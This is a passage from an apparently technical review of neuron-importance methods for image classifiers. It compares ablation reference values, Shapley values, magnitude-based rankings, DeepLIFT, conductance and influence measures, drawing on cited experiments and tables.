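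Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the result in general. They used networks made only of dense layers, in which a neuron is a single unit, and trained them on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. For each combination of settings, they averaged over 35 or 50 networks with different random starting weights. The reference state that did less damage varied with the activation function, the regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting during training) and the order in which they removed the neurons.

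On the digits and clothing, zero did less damage than the mean in ReLU networks trained with dropout, and its advantage was large in the second layer. This is expected, since dropout had already exposed those networks to zeros. The results were less clear for networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, where the mean sometimes did less damage. The mean was sometimes better in the first layer, though the difference there was very small, and zero was usually better in the second.

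These results show that zero's advantage doesn't hold for all ReLU networks. They don't refute those of Morcos and colleagues, because Amjad and colleagues tested no convolutional networks. VGG-16's convolutional layers resemble the CIFAR-10 networks more closely, but the original VGG-16 lacks their batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

### Tests on vision transformers

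A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention heads move information between the tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues removed randomly chosen neurons from the attention heads of ViT Base, where a neuron is one number in a head's output. They measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They ran the same test on three language models, with several kinds of random text for the resampling. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the vision transformer and two of the language models.

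| Model and share removed | Intact | Zero | Mean | Most common value | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Base, 50% | 80.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 2.3 to 7.6 |

In the vision transformer, the first three options gave nearly the same results, and the choice of neurons mattered more than the choice of reference. With 90% of the neurons removed, accuracy was 0.5% or lower under every option. The most common value did best in most of the language tests, but in RoBERTa it did worse than zero and the mean when few neurons were left.

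The near tie arises because these attention neurons don't pass through ReLU and most of them vary symmetrically around zero, so their mean, their most common value and zero are nearly the same number. The test is therefore weak evidence about VGG-16, where the mean of an active channel is always above zero. The poor result for resampling also needs care, because for the vision transformer Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from pictures of random pixels, which are a harsher substitute than another photograph.

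In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) did use other photographs, and found a case where zero is badly misleading. Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no part of the picture and absorb information about the whole picture. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers after every block of layers, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the network's output. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

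| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Mean over 5,000 pictures | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Registers from other pictures | 67.8 | 62.0 |

DINOv3 loses 36.6 points when its registers are set to zero, but it did just as well with averages, registers from a different picture, or random noise of matching mean and variance. Its performance depended on having values that resembled a register, and hardly at all on content specific to the picture. In the terms used above, nearly all the damage done by zero was spoofing.

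Replacing a component with its mean is a strong enough change to expose a component whose content matters. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token, which gathers the information for the final answer, with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%. This was the same as when they replaced it with zero, and no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

Using 100 pictures instead of 5,000 to estimate the mean changed the accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A small sample may also be enough to compute means for VGG-16, although a channel that responds to few pictures may need a larger one. A token is also far larger than a neuron. Each token here holds 384 numbers, and the replacement affected all of them in nearly every block.

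Zero did less harm than the mean in the CIFAR-10 networks and far more harm in DINOv3. These results are compatible, because the more damaging value in both cases was probably the one that the component rarely produces. A ReLU channel often outputs zero, but a register seems never to be near zero. Swapping DINOv3's registers between pictures left the patch features almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the originals (1 means the same direction), which suggests that the registers vary little from picture to picture. Setting them to zero reduced the similarity to 0.584.

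### Does the choice change which neurons look important?

A difference in overall damage matters less if the neurons keep the same ranking. The best figures on this come from language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed groups of components or neurons from five models, once using zeros and once using means, and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and whole blocks of dense layers. For groups of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they chose the neurons. It rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 for smaller groups of only the most consistently important neurons.

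A correlation of 0.80 still leaves over a third of the variation in one set of losses unexplained by the other. These figures are also for groups of neurons. APPLE ranks single channels and keeps only five per layer, so small differences can change the selection, and agreement on the top five could well be lower.

### Neuron Shapley: removing many neurons at once

Ablating one neuron at a time can understate the importance of redundant neurons, whichever reference state is used. Suppose two channels detect the same thing, and the network has an accuracy of 90% with either or both of them and 50% with neither. Removing one channel leaves accuracy at 90%, so each seems unimportant, although the network needs one of the two to reach that accuracy.

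Ghorbani and Zou solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among the members of a team. A neuron's value is its average contribution to every possible group of other neurons:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of neurons, S is any group that excludes neuron i, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups that exclude neuron i and are the same size as S, so all group sizes count equally. In the example, the first channel adds 40 points to the empty group and nothing to the group that already contains the second. Both channels have a value of 20 points.

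Ghorbani and Zou use the mean as the reference state for neurons outside S. They fix the output of each removed filter at its average over a set of validation images, which stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the average signal to the next layer. Readers can easily miss this because the paper calls the procedure "zeroing out".

"Neuron Shapley" applies its method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. There are far too many possible groups of filters to test them all, so the paper estimates each filter's value by removing filters in many random orders and recording how much performance drops at each step. It stops each run when the network has almost stopped working, and it spends further runs only on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain.

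Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, which shows that fixing filters at their means does little harm by itself, at least for 20 filters. But the Shapley values also depend on runs with many more filters fixed at their means, where the harm from unrealistic combinations could build up.

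The performance V can be any score, such as accuracy on a single class. In a network that identified gender from photographs of faces, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that lowered accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Removing these filters raised the accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining. If V were the class score for one picture, the method would give a short list of the neurons behind one answer, which is the kind of explanation APPLE is designed to produce. But it would need thousands of runs of the network, while APPLE needs one.

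## Do neurons with large weights or activations matter when they are removed?

APPLE's rankings can explain a classifier's answer only if neurons with large or very uneven activations or weights affect that answer more than other neurons do. A simple test is to compare the damage from removing the highest-ranked neurons with the damage from removing the same number at random.

### Single weights

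In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection's weight. A channel in layer 5 of VGG-16 has 2,304 outgoing connections, so their results don't apply directly to the channels that APPLE ranks.

The first test set one weight at a time to zero and measured the change in accuracy. It then compared the 10% of weights whose removal hurt accuracy most with the 10% that had the largest absolute values. On CIFAR-10 the two groups shared just over 25% of their weights, and the overlap was no higher for any other tenth of the ranking. Two random groups would share 10%, so a weight's size predicts the effect of removing it better than chance, but still poorly.

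The true overlap may be higher. ResNet-18, one of the networks Chen and colleagues tested, has about 11 million weights, but each test set has 6,000 pictures. The measured accuracy can therefore take only 6,001 values, so millions of weights must tie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing a single weight from a large network is close to noise, and they consider this test most reliable for small networks such as LeNet. In an appendix, they report an overlap of 42% for LeNet trained on charts of futures prices.

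The second test changed a tenth of the weights at a time without removing them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10. Within each row, the operation and its strength are the same for every group.

| Operation | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
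| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The largest weights are the most sensitive. Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying or dividing changes a large weight by more than a small one, so the first two rows are a fairer comparison. The size of the effect varies. On Mini-ImageNet, subtracting a constant from the largest weights caused a drop of only 15.7 points, against 2.4 for random weights.

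Part of the effect may come from which layers the weights are in, rather than from the individual weights. Chen and colleagues rank all the weights in the network together, and layers whose units have few inputs usually have larger weights. If the top tenth comes mostly from a few sensitive layers, changing it will do a lot of damage whichever of their weights it contains. APPLE compares neurons only within a layer, so it couldn't benefit from differences between layers.

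Their abstract adds that about a third of the top 10% have minimal impact, but the results don't show where this figure comes from.

In the third test, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The two ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. After losing that tenth, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. The abstract reports a much smaller drop, to 10–20% below the original accuracy, and they don't explain the difference.

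When Chen and colleagues divided the top tenth of weights into narrower bands, the lasting damage came from removing a band around the top 0.1%. The ResNets recovered almost fully from losing any other band. The researchers suggest that losing the whole top tenth may leave the network with too little capacity, but every tenth contains the same number of weights, so the number removed can't alone explain the failure.

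Retraining is also a poor test for an explanation, because a retrained network may learn to produce the right answer without a weight that was essential to the original network's answer.

### Whole channels

A channel can matter a lot even if removing any one of its 2,304 outgoing connections would barely affect the network. The low overlap for single weights therefore doesn't show that a sum or variance over a whole channel picks the wrong channels.

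The result for extreme weights carries over better. Suppose a channel's outgoing weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers, so their variance is 0.0001. Changing one of them to 1 raises the variance to about 0.0005 and the sum from zero to about 1, so the channel would rank higher on both of APPLE's weight measures. If the extreme weight were −1 instead, the variance would rise just as much, but the sum would fall to about −1, putting the channel near the bottom of the ranking by sum. Chen and colleagues ignore the sign, so their findings support the weight variance more than the weight sum.

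Removing whole filters is a closer test, and weight magnitude predicts the effect fairly well. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compared several scores with the measured effect of removing filters from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation with that effect was between 0.66 and 0.86 for weight magnitude and between 0.73 and 0.89 for a score that uses gradients, so weight magnitude alone achieved most of the gradient score's correlation. However, a filter that matters across many images may not have contributed to the classification of a particular one.

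Size-based measures also take little computation, since a weight statistic requires no run of the network and an activation statistic requires one. Molchanov and colleagues call removing every channel in turn the "oracle", and consider it far too computationally demanding for pruning because VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels and each removal must be tested on a whole dataset. The computation is less of a problem when explaining one picture. Layers 3 to 9, which Konam examined, have 2,048 channels, and a modern graphics processor can run VGG-16 that many times in seconds or minutes.

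Estimating the effect of removal from gradients takes even less computation. Let h be a neuron's activation, C the network's error and g the gradient of C with respect to h. If the error changed linearly as h fell to zero, it would change by −gh. Molchanov and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of removing the neuron as |gh|. For a feature map, they average gh over the positions before taking the absolute value. One forward and one backward pass provide g and h for every neuron.

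For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2. Ranking by activation would reverse their order. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its score, since multiplying the activation by c divides the gradient by c. The score is less accurate when the error curves sharply as the activation goes from h to zero, for instance because a ReLU in a later layer switches on or off.

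So cost is a reason to prefer APPLE's measures to full ablation, but hardly a reason to prefer them to activation times gradient.

### The most active neurons

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the most active neuron in each layer of four vision transformers and measured the change in accuracy. A neuron here is one unit in the dense block of a transformer layer. Removing the whole set changed accuracy by +0.07%, −0.15%, +0.16% and −2.80%, so the most active neurons hardly mattered in three of the four models.

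They compared this with a path built using gradients. Starting at the first layer, their method adds one neuron per layer, choosing the one that gives the whole path the highest joint score. To compute the score, it raises all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. Removing these paths lowered accuracy by 2.40% to 26.50%.

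The comparison is a hard test of activation size because it removes only one of the thousands of neurons in each dense block. APPLE keeps a much larger share, five of the 256 channels in layer 5 of VGG-16. Still, the gradient method was also limited to one neuron per layer, and it selected neurons that mattered when removed.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every picture in the ImageNet validation set. They then sorted the pictures by how strongly they activated the channel. On average, the top 0.2% of pictures accounted for 1.5% of a channel's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

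If activation had no bearing on the effect, those shares would be 0.2% and 10%. A picture in the top 10% therefore has about three times the average effect, which supports using activation size. But more than two thirds of the effect occurs on pictures outside that top 10%. The top 10% accounted for 12% of the effect in the first convolutional layer, barely more than chance, and for 39% in the last group of layers. APPLE uses layers from the earlier and middle parts of VGG-16, where activation size may be a weaker guide to a channel's effect.

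### Neurons that favour one class

A user who sees patches of a polar bear's nose may assume that a neuron specialised in such noses was important to the answer. Morcos and colleagues tested a related assumption, that channels specialised in one class matter more than others. They define a channel's class selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and m₂ is its average on all the other classes. A channel that averages 6 on polar bears and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The maximum is 1, for a channel that responds to only one class.

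Researchers set each unit to zero and measured the change in test loss. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 for a dense network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so the more selective channels in the convolutional network tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

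Selectivity is a ratio, so rescaling a channel doesn't change it. Its failure shows that a measure can avoid APPLE's scale problem and still be a poor indicator of importance.

Averaging over all classes makes selective channels look less important, though. Suppose removing one channel raises the loss by 0.5 on polar bears and has no effect on nine other classes, while removing another raises it by 0.06 on all ten. The second has the larger average effect, 0.06 against 0.05, but the first matters far more for explaining why a picture was classified as a polar bear. Morcos and colleagues also note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as noses.

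"On the importance of single directions for generalization" cites research on pruning and treats the size of a filter's weights as a better predictor of its importance than its selectivity. If selectivity also predicted importance, more selective filters should tend to have larger weights. Instead, selectivity was unrelated to weight size in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

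### Neurons that respond to an absence

A neuron can also affect the answer by becoming less active. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(f − s), where f comes from a fur detector and s from a detector for the snout of a particular dog breed. If f is 5 and the picture has no such snout, s is 0 and the neuron outputs 5. If the snout appears and s rises to 4, the output drops to 1. A high output is therefore evidence for fur without that snout. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer et al., 2026) calls this an encoded absence.

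One experiment tested for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, a patch of 48 by 48 pixels was pasted into a random corner of the 100 pictures that activated the channel most. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the image regions that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches had little effect, so damage to the picture can't explain most of the drop.

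In several examples, a channel responded to one dog breed, and features of a similar breed suppressed it. One channel was active for Border Collies, and parts of Leonbergers suppressed it.

An activation sum can miss this in two ways. When the snout is present, the neuron's activation is low, so the neuron ranks low, even though the drop in activation may have changed the answer. When the snout is absent, the neuron may rank first, but the deconvnet can trace its activation only to something in the picture, such as a patch of fur, so the user doesn't learn that the missing snout mattered.

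Lengerich and colleagues' correlation measure could in principle pick out such neurons, but only on pictures edited to add or remove the snout, not on noisy copies.

Missing an encoded absence can leave a classifier biased. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on pictures in which every benign lesion appeared next to a coloured patch. They applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The network then identified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising the use of this absence as well raised the 17% to 43%.

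### A pathway can reproduce the answer without explaining it

Another way to look for important neurons is to remove as many as possible while keeping the network's response to one picture the same. The remaining neurons form a pathway from input to output. Some researchers have taken this pathway to be the critical one, but *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that it isn't necessarily critical.

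Removing one neuron can switch on another. Suppose neuron C computes ReLU(A − B), where A is 2 and B is 3. C outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the class score. If we remove B, C outputs 2 and may make up for other neurons that the procedure has removed. The final pathway can then include C, although C was inactive when the network classified the image.

Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning procedure to show how many originally inactive neurons pruning can keep. At each step, it removes the active neuron that contributes least and leaves the inactive ones in place. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the original network. Distillation Guided Routing, a published method that learns a strength for each neuron, selected a much smaller share of inactive neurons, about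 8%, when all the strengths started at 1.

They instead selected neurons by contribution, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients from zero. Both give an inactive neuron a score of zero. To compare the pathways, they restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximised its response. For a picture of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced images of figs, while most of the pruned pathways produced images resembling noise. This is a visual check on a few examples, but they also found that heatmaps from the contribution-based pathways did well in tests that remove pixels.

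Khakzar and colleagues argue that when a neuron in a ReLU network is inactive, its feature is missing and the neuron contributes nothing. The second claim depends on using zero as the reference state, and it fails for encoded absences. If a snout pushes a neuron to zero, the neuron gets no credit, even though the class score would have been different without the snout. Excluding inactive neurons, as APPLE's gate is meant to do, therefore prevents one error but misses encoded absences.

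### How two recent tracing methods choose neurons

Unlike APPLE, NeurFlow and Granular Concept Circuits trace connected neurons through several layers. Neither relies on the size of activations or weights alone. Both define a neuron in a convolutional network as a whole channel.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the score for a class. For each target neuron, it finds the 50 image crops that activate that neuron most. It then scores every neuron in the layer below by integrated gradients, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the average gradient as the activation rises from zero. The 16 neurons with the largest absolute totals over the 50 crops become the next targets. Because absolute values are used, neurons that suppress the target can also be selected.

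In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) work forwards from neurons whose activation on one picture is in the top 1% of their own activations across all pictures. They set each of these neurons to zero and measure how much the activations in the next layer drop. They link two neurons if zeroing the first causes an unusually large drop in the second and the two share an above-average number of the pictures that activate them most.

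| | NeurFlow | Granular Concept Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The score for one class | Neurons unusually active on one picture |
| How it selects further neurons | Integrated gradients | Effect of ablation, and shared top pictures |
| Value that replaces a removed neuron | Not stated, presumably zero | Zero |
| Neurons that suppress others | Can be selected | Excluded |

Kwon and colleagues choose starting neurons by activation size, but they compare each neuron's activation with its own activations on other pictures. In the first section's example, neuron B is more likely to qualify than neuron A because it is further above its own average, even though A has the larger activation sum. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the order of its activations, so the rule also avoids APPLE's scale problem. However, it requires a large set of pictures and can't start from a neuron whose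 activation has fallen. The method excludes suppression again in the next layer, where it counts only drops and sets any rise to zero.

Both methods clearly beat random selection. When Cao and colleagues removed their selected neurons from a late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Kwon and colleagues removed equal numbers of neurons each time and measured the average class score before the softmax on 100 ImageNet pictures.

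| Network | Intact | Random neurons removed | Selected neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 |

Across the four networks, removing the selected neurons lowered the score by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.35 for random ones. The difference was much smaller in MobileNetV3.

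Random selection is a weak baseline, as it was for APPLE. Setting an inactive channel to zero changes nothing, so any method that picks active channels has an advantage over random selection. Random channels with similar activations on the same image would be a harder test, and ranking channels by activation alone would show whether the extra steps help.

Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow with one size-based ranking. For each of 100 target neurons, they selected 16 neurons in the layer below, either by integrated gradients or by the size of the weights connecting them to the target. They removed each set and counted how many of the target's original top 50 crops were still in its top 50. Removing the neurons selected by integrated gradients displaced about four more crops than removing those selected by weight size in ResNet-50, and less than one more in GoogLeNet.

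In that test, ranking by weight size nearly matched a far more elaborate method, but the ranking used only the weights leading to one chosen target. APPLE's weight measures don't specify a target, so they can't distinguish a channel that strongly affects neurons contributing to the answer "polar bear" from one that strongly affects irrelevant neurons.

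## How can a reference image or the weights themselves set each neuron's reference?

Ablation needs a separate run of the network for every neuron it tests. Other methods divide the class score among all the neurons of a layer without removing any. Most of them base a neuron's share on how far its activation is from a reference value. Some take the reference values from a second image, and others calculate them from the weights and the neurons' usual activations.

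### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which starts from a reference image that the user chooses. The network processes this image once, and each neuron's activation on it becomes that neuron's reference. If a nose detector outputs 5.0 on a picture of a polar bear and 0.2 on the reference image, its difference from the reference is 4.8.

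The method then works backwards from the class score and gives every neuron a multiplier, which is its contribution to the score per unit of difference. A simple ReLU network needs two rules:

- For a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight. The bias drops out because it is the same for both images.
- For a ReLU, the multiplier is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. This is the Rescale rule.

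DeepLIFT multiplies these numbers along each path from a neuron to the class score and adds up the products to get the neuron's multiplier. The neuron's contribution is its multiplier times its difference from its reference. One backward pass gives every neuron's contribution.

A neuron that computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when its inputs are (1, 1). The table shows how DeepLIFT divides the credit under two references.

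| | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Value before ReLU at the reference | −1 | 0 |
| Change before ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Change in h | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier of the ReLU | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

In both cases h rises from 0 to 1, but x₁ gets half of the credit under one reference and none under (1, 0), where it already has its full value. Both answers are valid because they explain different changes.

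In a photograph of a polar bear on snow, the neurons that respond to snow get almost no credit if the reference is the same scene without the bear, because their activations are nearly the same in both pictures. They may get a lot of credit if the reference is a black image.

All the reference activations come from one picture, so they are consistent with one another, unlike separately calculated means. DeepLIFT can also give credit to a neuron whose activation has fallen, which an activation sum can't do. In the earlier example of an encoded absence, a dog's snout lowered a neuron's output from 5 to 1. If the reference picture shows the fur without the snout, the neuron's difference from its reference is −4, and DeepLIFT counts the drop. With a black reference image, the neuron's reference activation might well be zero, and its output of 1 would look like a small rise.

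Rescaling neurons has no effect on the result, because a neuron's difference and its multiplier change by opposite factors.

The choice of reference image is therefore the main difficulty. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls it the method's only crucial setting besides the rule for ReLU and similar functions. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They use a black image for white handwritten digits, since the background is black. For DNA, they use the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence. Photographs have no obvious background of this kind. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) adapt DeepLIFT to VMamba, a recent type of image classifier, and average the results over four images of random noise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026)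 recommends checking how much the explanation changes across several references.

The Rescale rule can also mislead when inputs cancel. A small network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With inputs (5, 3) and reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 3, although the output depends on both numbers being large. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which applies the positive and negative changes in both orders and averages their effects. In this example, it gives each input a credit of 1.5.

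Shares of credit also differ from the effects of ablation. In the first example, setting either input to zero lowers h from 1 to 0, so each input has an ablation effect of 1. With a reference of (0, 0), however, each input has a share of 0.5. Kakati and Puhan make the general point that contributions can add up exactly without predicting what happens when someone changes the network's internal values.

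### Conductance

DeepLIFT jumps from the reference image to the picture in one step. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan's conductance, from *How Important Is a Neuron?*, follows the network as the reference image turns gradually into the picture. Let F be the class score, x the picture and x′ the reference image. The conductance of a neuron y is

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where i runs over the pixels, and the network evaluates both gradients on the mixed image x′ + α(x − x′). At α = 0 this is the reference image, and at α = 1 it is the picture. The factor ∂y/∂xᵢ measures how much pixel i changes the neuron, and ∂F/∂y measures how much the neuron changes the class score. Their product is the part of the pixel's influence that goes through this neuron.

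If we add up the conductances of a whole layer, the sum of (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) over its neurons is ∂F/∂xᵢ by the chain rule, provided that everything the network knows about the picture passes through that layer. The total is then

∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂F/∂xᵢ) dα = F(x) − F(x′)

because the expression under the integral is the rate at which the class score changes as α increases.

The reference image thus fixes the total conductance divided among the neurons in each layer. Suppose the score for "polar bear" is 12 on the photograph, 9 on the same snowy scene without the bear, and 1 on a black image. The conductances in every layer add up to 3 if the reference is the empty scene and 11 if it is the black image. Most of the 11 points would go to neurons that detect snow.

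Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance can be calculated without the sum over pixels. As the picture fades in, a program can record the neuron's activation at each step, multiply each change in activation by the current gradient ∂F/∂y, and add up the products. For example, if a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, the class score might rise with it at a rate of 1 until the activation reaches 1. If the score then stays constant, the conductance is 1, but the activation times the gradient on the final picture is 0 because the gradient there is 0.

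*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the path from the reference image to the picture affects how the total is divided, although the total itself depends only on the end points. A neuron's activation may rise and fall along this path, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on the reference image, reaches 3 on a half-faded version of the picture and returns to 0 on the picture itself. If the gradient is 2 on the way up and 1 on the way down, the neuron's conductance is 6 − 3 = 3. DeepLIFT would give it no credit, because its activation is the same on both images.

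NeurFlow, described in the previous section, also averages gradients along a path, but it raises the neurons' activations directly from zero. Conductance gradually changes the input from the reference image to the actual image, so each neuron starts from its activation on the reference image.

### How well did conductance do in tests?

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as a possible reference for pictures. They tested conductance on a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, treating each whole filter as a neuron. For each of 100 pictures, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and measured how far the class score fell each time. Conductance correlated with this fall at 0.79, compared with the earlier figures of 0.07 for plain activation and 0.92 for activation times gradient.

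As noted earlier, this test favours activation times gradient. It also doesn't match conductance, because Dhamdhere and colleagues removed a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which forces its output to zero, while conductance starts from the filter's activation on the reference image. A filter whose activation stays at 3 all the way from the reference image to the photograph has a conductance of zero, but setting that activation to zero could change the score considerably.

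In a second test, they removed high-conductance filters until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average, and more than ten for only three of the 100 pictures. They don't report how many it would have taken with activation times gradient, which did better in the first test.

They also tested whether the chosen filters could distinguish classes. They made four sets of five classes, such as five breeds of dog or five kinds of boat, and used about 30 pictures per class to find the filters with the highest average importance for any class. They then trained a linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other pictures per class. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, in per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

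| Measure used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Activation × gradient | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance did best at every size, and its lead was largest with five filters, the number APPLE keeps per layer. With 20 filters, it led activation times gradient by only 3.4 points, or about 14 of 400 images. Plain activation did worst at every size. This is evidence against ranking filters by activation sum, although it concerns the filters that matter for a class, not those behind a single prediction.

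Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje removed the mismatch in the ablation test by setting neurons to their activations on the reference image. They used a small network for handwritten digits and a black reference image. In each convolutional layer, they reset the 10% of neurons furthest from their references and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than conductance's in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the reference did about as well as conductance, but they warn against relying on this elsewhere, because the gradient can be zero where a neuron has already had its full effect.

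These results favour DeepLIFT, but it has a theoretical weakness. Its rules depend on the individual operations inside the network, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores. Conductance avoids this when both networks contain the same neuron and it has the same effect on the output in each.

Researchers still use both ideas. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) used integrated gradients with ten steps to compute the contributions of ResNet-50's channels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and found that contributions were concentrated in fewer places than activations. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) used conductance to help choose among models that process both images and text.

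### Replacing the reference image with many pictures

The half-faded images between a black reference and a photograph are unlike anything in the training data. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoid them by averaging over real pictures. A neuron's influence is

χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ) P(x) dx

where zⱼ is the neuron's activation, g is the output as a function of the activations in its layer, and P is a distribution of pictures. In practice, a program computes the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron on each picture and takes the average.

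The user chooses both P and the output to suit the question. If P contains one picture, the influence is the plain gradient on that picture. If P contains all the polar bear pictures, the influence shows which neurons the network is sensitive to for the class as a whole. For the output, Leino and colleagues used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" to ask why VGG-16 scored one class higher than the other. In layer 8, the most influential feature map mostly responded to the car's roof.

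They tested the measure in VGG-16's first dense layer, which has 4,096 neurons. For each of five classes, they kept the neurons with the largest positive and negative influences, set the rest to zero and used the remaining network to decide whether a picture belonged to the class. The table gives the recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network recognised.

| Class | Full network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
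|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
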